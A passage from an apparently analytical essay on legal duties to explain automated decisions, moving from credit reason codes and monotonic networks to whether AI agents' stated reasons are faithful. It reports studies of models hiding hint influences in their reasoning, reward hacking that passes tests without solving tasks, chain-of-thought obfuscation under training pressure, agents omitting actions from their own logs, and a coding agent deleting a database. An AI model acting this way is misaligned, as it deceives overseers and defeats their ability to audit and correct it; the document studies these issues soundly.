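American consumer credit offers a longer test than the lawsuits over public algorithms, because lenders have had to give refused applicants specific reasons since the 1970s. Over that time, they have moved from points tables to statistical models and, in some cases, to machine learning. If reason-giving rules affect how companies build models, the effect should be visible in credit scoring.

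### What lenders must tell a refused applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending, and amendments in 1976 added the duty to give reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) connects this duty to the Act's purpose: if the stated reasons didn't have to match the real ones, a lender could refuse someone because of race and give a harmless reason instead.

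Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) oversees, sets out the details. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. It must either give its reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The regulation and its official commentary set several conditions:

- The reasons must be specific. It isn't enough to tell applicants that they failed to reach the qualifying score.
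- They must be factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a main one.
- The lender must name a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.
- The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.

Lenders do not have to give a fixed number of reasons, although the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help. They usually give the reasons as reason codes, which are standard phrases that name the factors. The regulation's appendix, which CustomsMobile reproduces, contains optional sample forms, and a lender that uses them properly satisfies the duty.

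A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, concerns the source of the information a lender used. Dankworth, Gesser and colleagues explain in *Adverse Action Notice Compliance Considerations for Creditors That Use AI* (2023) that a lender whose refusal relied on a credit score must disclose the score and the factors that lowered it. Listing those factors doesn't replace giving the reasons for the refusal, because the lender may have weighed other things too.

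Regulation B therefore requires a faithful explanation, but only a very short one. Applicants learn which factors counted against them, but not how much each one counted or what would have led to approval.

### Reasons from a points table

In a points table, each factor earns the applicant some points and the lender adds them up. A standard way to find the reasons for a refusal, called "points below maximum", is to compare the points the applicant earned for each factor with the most anyone could earn. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons.

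The applicant below is invented. She needs 160 points for a loan.

| Factor | Her record | Points | Maximum | Points below maximum | Average of applicants who just passed | Points below that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments in two years | One | 50 | 75 | 25 | 70 | 20 |
| Share of card limits in use | 85% | 15 | 60 | **45** | 40 | **25** |
| Age of oldest account | Two years | 20 | 55 | **35** | 30 | 10 |
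| Recent applications for credit | One | 25 | 30 | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| Total | | 110 | 220 | 110 | 165 | 55 |

Her two largest shortfalls are in card use and the age of her oldest account, so the notice gives those as its reasons. These reasons are faithful because they come from the same addition that led to the refusal.

However, the commentary doesn't name this method and instead describes two others. One compares the applicant with the average for people who just passed, and the other with the average for all applicants. Lenders can use a different method only if its results are substantially similar to those of one of these two. The last two columns of the table use the first method, which changes her second reason from the age of her oldest account to her late payment. Even when anyone can follow the whole model, the lender has to choose a comparison, and that choice can change the reasons.

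She also can't tell from the reasons how to get the loan. She is 50 points short, and full marks for card use would add only 45.

### Why a neural network breaks the method

The points-below-maximum method also works for logistic regression, a standard statistical model that multiplies each input by a fixed weight. For each input, the lender multiplies the weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the best possible value.

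A neural network passes its inputs through layers of connected nodes, so each input can affect the score along many paths rather than through a single weight. Ordinary training doesn't make those effects all point the same way. McBurnett, Turner and colleagues, in *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, describe a network for risky car loans that gave people higher scores the more overdue debt they had. Several inputs overlapped, and the network had learned the wrong direction for this one. Because a large overdue debt counted as the best value, someone with none would lose points, and the lender might have to give "amount past due" as a reason for refusing them.

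Developers can prevent this by forcing each input to push the score in one direction only, which makes the relationship monotonic. If *f* is the score and a higher value of input *xⱼ* should help the applicant, the developer requires that, for every possible applicant:

∂f/∂xⱼ ≥ 0

The sign reverses for inputs such as overdue debt. The best value of each input is then always at one end of its range, so the points-below-maximum method works again.

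*Trusted AI*, by FICO, which sells credit scores, explains one way to impose the constraint. The developer labels each input +1 or −1 according to the direction in which it should push the score, and training assigns labels to the nodes in between. A connection's weight must be positive if it joins nodes with the same label and negative if it joins nodes with opposite labels. In FICO's example, the share of a balance that a customer repays affects the score through one node, over connections weighted −2.2 and −1.7. The product of these weights is positive, so repaying more raises the score.

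### Patents that name the duty

The credit bureau Equifax began filing patent applications for a similar idea in March 2015. *Optimizing neural networks for risk assessment* (Turner and McBurnett, 2021) describes adjusting a network repeatedly until its output is monotonic in every input. The same network can then produce both a credit score and "adverse action codes", another name for reason codes.

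To find the codes, the software first calculates the score of an imaginary applicant, *x\**, who has the best value for every input. It then replaces one value at a time with the real applicant's:

impact of input j = f(x\*) − f(x\* with the applicant's value for j)

The inputs that lower the applicant's score the most become the reasons given. In a points table, the drops from all the inputs add up to the applicant's total shortfall, but in a neural network they may not, because the effect of one input can depend on the others.

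A second patent, *Optimizing neural networks for generating analytical or predictive outputs* (Jordan, Turner and McBurnett, 2021), describes changing the number of nodes or layers, or the inputs, until the network meets the constraint.

These patents are good evidence that a duty to explain can affect a model's design. Turner and McBurnett explain that the methods for finding the reasons for a refusal (the legal term is "adverse action") in logistic regression may not work for machine learning, so they changed the network that calculates the score.

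But a patent doesn't show that lenders used the design. The constraint wasn't new either, since the patent cites research on monotonic networks from 1993. Equifax filed its application almost 40 years after the duty to give reasons began. Until then, most lenders used points tables or logistic regression, which yield reasons easily, so the duty had little effect on design until lenders wanted more complicated models.

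### What Equifax's comparison found

McBurnett and colleagues, who all worked at Equifax, tested whether a simpler model could supply the reasons for a network's score. They built a constrained network with 30 inputs and a logistic regression to stand in for it. Among people the network scored at 400, the stand-in's scores ranged from 348 to 563. The two models' reason codes differed in content or order for 95% of consumers. For one person, the network's main reason was the number of debts in collection, while the stand-in's was heavy use of bank cards, which was not among the network's top four reasons. Equifax therefore requires the model that calculates a score to also produce the reasons for it.

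They then compared constrained and unconstrained networks with the same 56 inputs, and found that 99.79% of the unconstrained network's reason codes differed in content or order from those of the constrained one.

This result is less damning than it looks, because the networks were different models that gave people different scores, so their reasons should differ too. McBurnett and colleagues treat the constrained network's reasons as the correct ones, and Equifax sells that kind of network. A strange reason can also accurately describe the model. If a network really does lower someone's score for having no overdue debt, "amount past due" is the right factor to report, and the commentary requires lenders to disclose factors even when their relevance is unclear. The constraint makes reasons sensible and gives applicants something to act on, which is more than Regulation B strictly requires.

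McBurnett and colleagues also interpret the law more strictly than the CFPB does. They rule out explanations that use other consumers' data, but both methods in the commentary compare the applicant with other applicants.

Finally, they report that unconstrained networks fit random patterns in old data and become less accurate than constrained ones within a few months of use. If so, lenders would have a good reason to use the constraint even without a duty to explain.

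### What the constraint costs in accuracy

Chen and Ye (2022), in *Monotonic Neural Additive Models*, state their motive more directly. The two university researchers cite the CFPB's position on complex algorithms and write that "accuracy is not our primary concern, but rather, regulatory compliance". Their model gives each input its own small neural network and adds up the results:

β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

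The total determines the estimated probability of default. Because each input has its own curve, a person can plot all the curves and see what the model does.

Training penalises any curve that goes in the wrong direction. It also compares related inputs, so a longer delay in payment must count against a customer more than a shorter one. In the model without this second constraint, customers who were already 30 days late could get a better score by waiting another month to pay.

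The table shows how well models with constraints rank borrowers by risk. The measure, AUC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing would score 50%. For the European lender, McBurnett and colleagues reported a related measure, converted here to AUC.

| Data | Constrained network | Unconstrained model | Logistic regression |
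|---|---|---|---|
| Personal loans from a European lender (McBurnett and colleagues) | 71.1% | 71.2% | Not reported |
| Credit cards in Taiwan (Chen and Ye) | 79.2% | 78.9% | 73.6% |
| Public competition data (Chen and Ye) | 80.0% | 80.0% | 77.9% |

The constrained network performed almost as well as the unconstrained one on all of these datasets. Logistic regression did worse by about two percentage points on one and more than five on another. A duty that pushes lenders towards constrained networks therefore reduces performance much less than one that forces them back to the simplest models. But Chen and Ye's unconstrained network had only two nodes in its middle layer, which they found was enough for their data. Larger networks might do better with the hundreds of inputs that some lenders use.

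The constraint can also correct for misleading data. In the Taiwanese records, customers who were four months late defaulted less often than those who were three months late, perhaps because debt collectors had intervened. An unconstrained model can learn from this to treat a longer delay as a lower risk.

### Explaining a complex model afterwards

Not every seller of credit models favours constraining them. Zest AI (2025), whose software explains complex lending models, objects to established companies' efforts to steer the industry towards "interpretable" models. It says its own experiment confirmed that its explanations are accurate. Equifax, FICO and Zest AI all have a commercial interest in this debate, so independent tests matter more than their claims.

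FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, ran such a test with Stanford researchers. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, built four credit models from real credit bureau records, ranging from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs. Seven companies, including Zest AI, applied their explanation tools to these models, and the researchers added several open-source tools. They assessed three things:

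- **Fidelity:** whether a tool reliably found the inputs related to a prediction.
- **Consistency:** whether different tools found the same inputs.
- **Usability:** whether the results helped with a task, such as showing applicants how to improve their chances.

FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) found that some explainability tools reliably identified important inputs even in complex models, but none was best at every task. It stresses that lenders need to choose the right tool for the model and task. It also reports that some lenders respond to concerns about transparency by limiting a model's complexity in advance, some by explaining the model afterwards, and some by doing both. The duty to give reasons has therefore influenced some models, but lenders can also try to comply without changing theirs.

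Even an exact calculation can leave lenders to choose which reason to give for refusing credit. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) uses the mathematics behind SHAP to compare a refused applicant with people who passed, and the contributions add up exactly to the difference in scores. But if the model groups several facts about card debt, a large contribution from that group could reflect high use of the limit, a high balance or a low limit.

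FinRegLab's findings also weaken the argument that explanations are the best protection against discrimination. Lenders have traditionally looked for the inputs that contribute most to racial or other disparities, then removed or adjusted them. In the tests, this made models less accurate and barely fairer. Software that generated many alternative models did better on both accuracy and fairness, and it didn't need an explanation of the original model first.

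### What Regulation B still requires

The CFPB issued two circulars that applied the duty to complex algorithms. According to Dankworth and colleagues, the bureau said in 2022 that lenders can't excuse a failure to give reasons by saying their technology is too complicated or opaque. In 2023 it added that lenders may not rely on the sample forms if the listed reasons don't accurately describe the real ones.

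The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the bureau's statement that the withdrawal "is not necessarily final". For now, the bureau does not enforce or rely on either circular.

But the circulars only interpreted a duty that exists without them. As of August 2026, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* still required lenders to give the factors they had actually scored, with no exception for complex algorithms. NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn circulars in court. A lender that told applicants only that its neural network had rejected them would be breaking the law, as it would have been in 2022.

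In November 2025, the CFPB proposed to narrow Regulation B's rules on unintentional discrimination, discouraging people from applying, and special credit programmes, but not its duty to give reasons. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations sued on 29 October 2026 over the removal or narrowing of three protections in the regulation.

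### SCHUFA's simpler score

SCHUFA, the German credit bureau whose scores the CJEU treated as automated decisions in 2023, has since redesigned its score. The new version assigns a set number of points for each of 12 criteria, and the total ranges from 100 to 999. The criteria include the age of a person's oldest bank contract, how long they have lived at their current address, recent credit enquiries, recent instalment loans and unpaid debts. SCHUFA postponed the launch from late 2025 to March 2026.

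SCHUFA said it wanted a score that people could understand and recalculate themselves. A points table lets it explain a person's result by showing the points for each criterion, which is close to what the CJEU later required in *Dun & Bradstreet*.

The timing suggests that the rulings played a part, but SCHUFA also had other motives. It had faced years of public criticism and had begun a transparency campaign before the 2023 ruling, including an online score simulator in 2022. The main changes were fewer inputs and more openness about how they affect the score. SCHUFA's older scores mostly used logistic regression, so it was not replacing a black box with an interpretable model. Even so, it changed the score itself, which is more than the sceptics would expect.

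### From loans to agents

Credit engineers could comply by changing the model because they can calculate what the duty to give reasons requires, and because the constrained design is only slightly less accurate. Agent developers are in a similar position only if a separate scoring model makes the decision.

Suppose a lender's agent reads pay slips and bank statements, requests a credit report, calculates a score and sends the decision. Regulation B's commentary already covers decisions with several stages. If an applicant fails at the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the score. If she passes but an employee refuses her after reading the file, the reasons must come from what the employee reviewed. If her score falls in a middle band and an employee refuses her, the reasons must come from both the score and the employee's review.

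The points-below-maximum method can't establish which facts actually affected a language model's decision. So, as in the recruitment example, the lender has good reason to use the language model only to collect facts and leave the decision to a constrained model.

Reason codes would also leave some of an agent's mistakes undisclosed. If the text-extraction program returned an empty page for an applicant's scanned pay slip, the agent might record no income and refuse the loan. The lender could correctly give "income" as the reason without revealing the error, because it doesn't have to explain how income counted against the applicant.

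A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 might reveal more. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes. The applicant would then probably see that her income was missing. For an agent, a duty to show the data may therefore be more useful than a duty to name the main factors.

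Other features of credit scoring are harder to transfer to agents. A one-directional constraint requires inputs that someone can rank from better to worse, which is possible for overdue debt but not for the paragraphs of a CV or the emails in an inbox. A credit model also makes one calculation from a known set of inputs, while an agent may take different steps each time and produce many outputs. Lenders can choose their reasons from a standard list, but nobody could write such a list for everything a general-purpose agent might do.

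Lenders also face regular checks. Courts have examined the reasons in their notices, and examiners visit banks. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. Most companies that use agents have no such examiner. If a language model makes the decision, the most readily available reasons are the ones the model writes itself, and neither the company nor an examiner has a table of points to check them against.

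## Whether an agent's stated reasons can be trusted as evidence

An employer that uses a language model to rank applicants may have only the model's written reasons, such as "no licence found", to explain a ranking. Models can easily write fluent reasons, and since 2023 researchers have been testing whether those reasons identify what drove the output. Their results suggest that written reasons can help investigators decide where to look but are weak evidence on their own.

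### Planting a hint

The true cause of a model's answer is usually unknown, so researchers plant one. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used what has become the standard procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, since the hint very probably caused the switch.
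4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of the cases kept in step 3 whose reasoning acknowledges the hint.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early test, run by Miles Turpin and colleagues in 2023, of whether models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers. Turpin's team reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the position and instead argued in detail for the wrong answers.

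In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave six kinds of hint about the answer to two models trained to reason at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning in about 25% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 39%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so an explanation's apparent thoroughness is not evidence that it is honest.

In Young's newer tests, 12 models whose weights anyone can download switched answers 10,276 times. Their faithfulness rates averaged 69.7% and ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rates varied little with model size but a lot with the kind of hint.

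| What the hint told the model | Share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The first row matters for agents that remember past tasks, because such an agent might repeat an earlier judgement about an applicant while writing reasons that make the decision look like a new assessment.

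These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model explain the difference. Classifying Young's cases a second way raised the average from 69.7% to 82.6%. Two expert witnesses could therefore read the same log and disagree about how often the agent's stated reasons were faithful.

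Which text a company keeps also matters. In a rough keyword count, signs of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. A company that stored only the agent's final report would lose most of this evidence.

### Influences that arrive through a tool

In most of these tests, the hint is in the user's message. Agents also take in information from emails, databases and their own stored notes, and their reasoning is less likely to include influences from these sources.

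*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model's reasoning shows the influence of a user's preferences on its answer. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the model received identically worded information about the user's political leanings either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call. When the answer matched those leanings, the researchers checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor it.

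All 15 models recorded that decision less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from a message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails than when a summary stated it. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between messages and tools by at most 7 points.

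Some of these answers probably matched the user's preference by coincidence, because each scenario had two opposing sides and the answers followed the preference only about half the time. Such matches could make the reasoning look less faithful than it was. Coincidence less convincingly explains why every model did worse when the same words came from a tool. The researchers also wrote the tool calls themselves, so the test does not show what happens when an agent chooses its own.

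While looking up interview times, the recruitment agent might read an email in which a manager complains about staff with long commutes. As a result, it could rank applicants who live far away lower, even if its chain of thought discusses only their experience.

### Why a mention is better evidence than silence

Hint tests may overstate how unfaithful models' reasoning is in ordinary work. Barez and colleagues cite research that cautions about this, although they consider any notable unfaithfulness dangerous. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. A hint lets a model answer without that reasoning. An agent comparing 80 CVs probably needs its notes, and if a later step ranks applicants from them, a note such as "no licence found" can directly affect the ranking. But the same paper cites evidence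 that models sometimes keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

The most common failure in these tests is that the agent leaves out a factor that influenced its decision. If an agent writes in its chain of thought that an applicant lives too far away, she has fairly good evidence that distance played a part, but the absence of any mention of distance is poor evidence for the employer that it played none.

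Reasons that an agent gives afterwards, when asked, are weaker evidence still. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model partly used something like a lookup table for adding numbers of roughly those sizes. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. The confession that the coding agent wrote after deleting PocketOS's database is also evidence of this weaker kind.

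### When training makes reasons less informative

Developers can also make a model's reasons less informative by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a good score without properly doing the task, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

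According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61% during training, measured by how often related terms appeared. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions, however, rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

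Anyone who judged this model by its reasoning alone would have thought it was improving. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. At the end, the model still disclosed almost two-thirds of its shortcuts in its reasoning. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

A legal duty could have the same effect. Suppose regulators accept a sensible-looking chain of thought as proof that a recruitment agent is fair, while rejected applicants' lawyers search the logs for embarrassing passages. A developer could then penalise the model whenever its reasoning mentions an applicant's address. The agent might keep using addresses without mentioning them, so the employer's logs would look cleaner but be less useful as evidence.

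In small experimental settings, *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found that penalising a model for admitting in its final output that it had cheated also removed the admission from its reasoning. A developer who trained an agent to write more acceptable refusal letters might therefore make its reasoning log less reliable as evidence, even without training on the reasoning itself, although nobody has shown this for a hiring system.

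Training can also make a model's stated reasons more truthful. *CRoS* (2026) presents a method that rewards reasoning for affecting the answer. In its examples, a model trained this way followed a misleading hint and named it, while models trained by other methods followed the same hint without mentioning it. Which kind of training a law encourages probably depends on how inspectors check the reasons. Developers gain from making the reasons true if inspectors plant hints and look for them in the reasons, but if inspectors only read the reasons, developers gain from making them read well. There is no evidence so far that any developer has trained on a model's reasons because of a legal duty.

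### Finding the step that caused the failure

A court deciding who should pay needs to know what caused the loss, but the trace may contain hundreds of steps. Researchers have tried to automate the search for the cause. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of failed runs by systems in which several agents work together. Each run is labeled with the agent responsible and the step where the decisive mistake occurred.

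In the study, language models searched each log for the mistake in three ways. In the first, the model read the whole log and named the agent and step responsible. In the second, it read the log one step at a time until it reported a mistake. In the third, it picked the half of the log it judged to contain the mistake, then did the same within that half.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives the original accuracy in finding the step as 25.5% on one of the two sets of runs and 8.8% on the other. Finding the responsible agent is easier because there are only a few to choose from. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found that, on the runs by hand-built systems, GPT-4o named the right agent 59.8% of the time but the right step only 6.9% of the time. The paper concludes that such a model "often blames the right agent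 for the wrong reason".

*FALAT* (2026) did better by following how each step depends on earlier ones. Its best version found the right step in 46.0% of runs by automatically generated systems and 29.1% of runs by hand-built ones, and the right agent in 68.0% and 73.0%. Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest model tested without such a method, found the right step in 38.8% and 18.9%. Newer models may do better, but real tasks can also be much longer. The 1,140 failed runs in *LongRCA Bench* (2026) are on average about seven times as long as those in Who&When.

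In an ordinary American civil case, the claimant has to show that the defendant's fault or a product defect more likely than not caused the harm. A tool that picks the right step less than half the time can't prove that by itself, though it can help an expert decide where to look first. Naming the right agent is more useful if different companies supplied the agents, because it suggests whom to sue.

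The scores may also measure something slightly different from causation. *Structural Baselines Matter* warns that a method can score well by learning where in a run the labelled mistake tends to occur. It also cites studies arguing that labelling a single step as the mistake often makes no sense. In the scanned CV example, text extraction returned an empty page, the model treated the empty page as a missing licence, and no rule stopped the run. Fixing any one of the three might have prevented the harm to the applicant. Courts are used to harm with several causes, but a method generally earns a point on these benchmarks for naming just one.

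Some newer methods change a step and check whether the task then succeeds. *SIRCA* (2026) notes that this test alone often can't distinguish the original error from later steps that passed it on. Correcting the note "no licence found" might fix the applicant's result just as well as correcting the empty page. If one company made the extraction program and another made the ranking agent, which of them pays could depend on where the error began.

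### Rerunning the agent on changed facts

An expert who doubts the stated reasons can run the agent again with one fact changed to see whether that fact affected the decision. This test doesn't rely on anything the model wrote about itself.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated such experiments in *Would this change your answer?*. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B model explained a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min) and gave the wrong range for the function's results in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", without changing what the function did, the error appeared in only one of 30 responses, which showed that the original names had been misleading the model.

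Each investigation involved 5 to 15 such experiments and cost about $1 to $2. The researchers trusted the measured changes but not the investigating model's explanations, many of which were probably incomplete or partly wrong. They also tested three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none helped another model predict the effect of a change better than reading the transcript alone. This result fits Yao's view that courts should not try to look inside the neural network.

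The same approach could settle whether the empty page or the applicant's address caused her low ranking in the hiring example, a question the log left open. In an illustration with invented figures, an expert restores everything the agent had when it ranked the applicants, then runs the ranking 100 times in each of three versions.

| What the agent receives | Refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| The original record, with the empty page | 82 |
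| The same record, with a readable copy of her CV | 35 |
| The original record, with an address near the warehouse | 80 |

The runs must be repeated because a language model's output can vary. Even with the empty page, the agent shortlists her in 18 runs out of 100, so a single rerun could easily mislead a court. A readable CV reduces refusals by 47 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12 points. Changing the address changes them by only two points, which could be chance.

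These rates describe what usually happens, while the court has to decide about one refusal. At least 47 of the 82 refusals, or 57%, would not have happened with a readable CV. This minimum assumes that all 35 runs that refused her with a readable CV would also have refused her with the empty page. The maximum is 65 of the 82, or 79%, which assumes that the 18 runs that shortlisted her with the empty page would all have refused her with a readable CV. Under either assumption, the empty page more likely than not caused the refusal. If a readable CV had reduced refusals only from 82 to 60, the range would be 27% to 49%, and she would not meet that standard.

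The result could also support the explanation that she would probably have been shortlisted with a readable copy of the same CV. The CJEU said a national court could accept this kind of explanation. However, as Bordt and colleagues warned, the company could report only the change that is least awkward for it. A court could prevent this by letting the applicant or an independent expert choose the changes.

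The test is possible only if the employer kept:

- the exact instructions and prompts, including the other 79 CVs or the text extracted from them;
- everything that tools returned before the ranking;
- any notes the agent had stored from earlier tasks;
- the versions of the agent's code and language model, with settings such as how much randomness the model uses;
- the fixed rules and permissions that applied at the time.

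That is considerably more than the AI Act clearly requires, and much of it is other people's personal data.

Even a complete record may be useless if the vendor has withdrawn the model or updated it under the same name. Young could not rule out that the DeepSeek-R1 available through an online service had changed since Anthropic tested it, and an employer might not be able to either. If the replacement model rejects the applicant in 30 of 100 runs on the original record, the employer learns how the new model behaves but not why the old one rejected her. The employer could avoid this problem by running a model whose weights it holds, or by getting the vendor to promise access to old versions.

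Live tools make a rerun harder in other ways. The calendar and applicant database will have changed, so the expert must replay the responses recorded in the log. The expert must also use an isolated copy of the system, or the agent might send another 75 refusals. But changing a fact can cause the agent to take a step it did not take the first time. Given a readable CV, it might look up the applicant's licence number in an official register it had not consulted before, and the log would contain no response to replay. The expert would have to supply one, and the other side could challenge it. A single ranking step is therefore easier to rerun than a long task in which each action depends on the last.

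### Human reasons are unreliable too

All this may seem to ask more of agents than courts ask of people. Judges accept written reasons from officials, doctors and managers without proof that those reasons actually led to the decision.

People often don't know those causes. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right but said they chose it for its quality. When asked whether position had influenced them, almost all said no. Turpin's models behaved similarly when an answer's position influenced them.

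American courts have avoided investigating what caused an official's decision. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court said that lawyers should not have questioned the agriculture secretary about how he had reached a decision. Courts can still reject a stated reason that the evidence contradicts. In 2019, the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the record showed that the explanation was contrived.

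The comparison is strongest when the law requires a justification. If a benefits agent writes that a claimant's income is too high, a tribunal can check the income and the legal limit, whatever happened inside the model. The note "no licence found" would help the warehouse applicant in the same way, because she could prove it wrong. The comparison is much weaker for discrimination claims, which often depend on the real cause of the decision. An employer may give a valid reason for rejecting someone when it actually rejected her because of her age.

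Human reasons also come with safeguards that a model's reasons lack. An official can testify under oath, face questions about similar cases and be punished for lying. A company can train a model to give reasons that look acceptable across thousands of decisions, and one unstated bias can affect all of them. However, if the employer has kept the record and the model, a court can ask for the decision to be rerun 100 times with one fact changed, which is impossible with an official.

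## What developers of agents have built, and how much of it the law explains

To rerun an agent's decision and trust the result, a court needs a record of the decision that nobody has altered. Researchers have recently built several systems that protect such records or limit what agents may do, and some cite the AI Act as a motive. Companies have also added approval prompts and traces to the agents they sell, but they had reasons to do so apart from any law.

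### How a tamper-evident log works

A tamper-evident log relies on hashes, which are short digital fingerprints calculated from data. Changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint. Each entry's fingerprint covers its own content and the fingerprint of the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ joined to entry i)

Here *H* is the hash function and *hᵢ* is the fingerprint of entry *i*. The three entries below come from the hiring example. Their fingerprints are invented and much shorter than real ones.

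| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Database returns applicant 52's CV | 000 | 7c1 |
| 2 | Text extraction returns 0 characters | 7c1 | a83 |
| 3 | Model notes "no licence found" | a83 | f26 |

Suppose the employer later changes entry 2 to "2,140 characters", so that the model appears to have read the CV. Whether anyone can detect this depends on how much else the employer changes:

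1. If the employer changes only the text, the fingerprint of entry 2 should now be d57, but the log still gives a83. Anyone who recalculates it will see the mismatch.
2. If the employer also replaces a83 with d57 in entry 2, entry 3 still gives a83 as the previous fingerprint, so the chain breaks there.
3. If the employer then rewrites entry 3 to match, the chain is consistent again, but it now ends in 4be instead of f26. Only someone who has a separate copy of f26 can detect the change.

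*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that recalculates the whole chain and reports the first break. The system also gives the operator the latest fingerprint to store elsewhere, which is the protection needed in the third case.

Chaining adds very little time to an AI workflow. In tests reported in *AuditWeave* (2026), it took 93 times as long as adding entries to a plain list, but a single processor core still recorded about 44,600 events a second, or roughly 0.02 milliseconds per event. A typical step in a workflow takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds.

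### What an intact log cannot prove

A hash chain protects false entries as well as true ones. If the extraction program had wrongly reported 2,140 characters at the time, the log would preserve that mistake.

The hash chain also cannot reveal that an action was never logged. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that an agent's log looks the same whether an action never happened or the agent left it out. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a log kept by the agent's own software. The hash chain flagged none, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

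Log entries can also disappear by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when two processes wrote to the same log at once, the log lost 9.66% of its records without warning, and with eight processes it lost 31.32%.

Zhao proposes a second record that the agent does not write. Suppose the employer claims that a recruiter approved all 75 refusals. The agent's log contains 74 and its chain is intact, but the company's mail gateway delivered 75. The auditor can tell that a refusal is missing from the log, but not whether the agent sent it or a person used the same account.

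Approvals need a second record too. If only the agent's own chat window records that the recruiter clicked "approve", the auditor can't check the click against another source. Zhao proposes having a separate server issue each permission and tie it to a particular recipient and message. To support its claim, the employer needs records that would have revealed any unapproved refusal, since a single one would disprove it. Even complete records would not show what the recruiter understood when approving.

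### Research systems that cite the law

In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) argues that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what agents do on their computers. Zhang's software, PunkGo, checks that the agent is allowed to act on the chosen target and has enough of its activity budget left, then logs the action. It can also hold certain actions until a person approves them.

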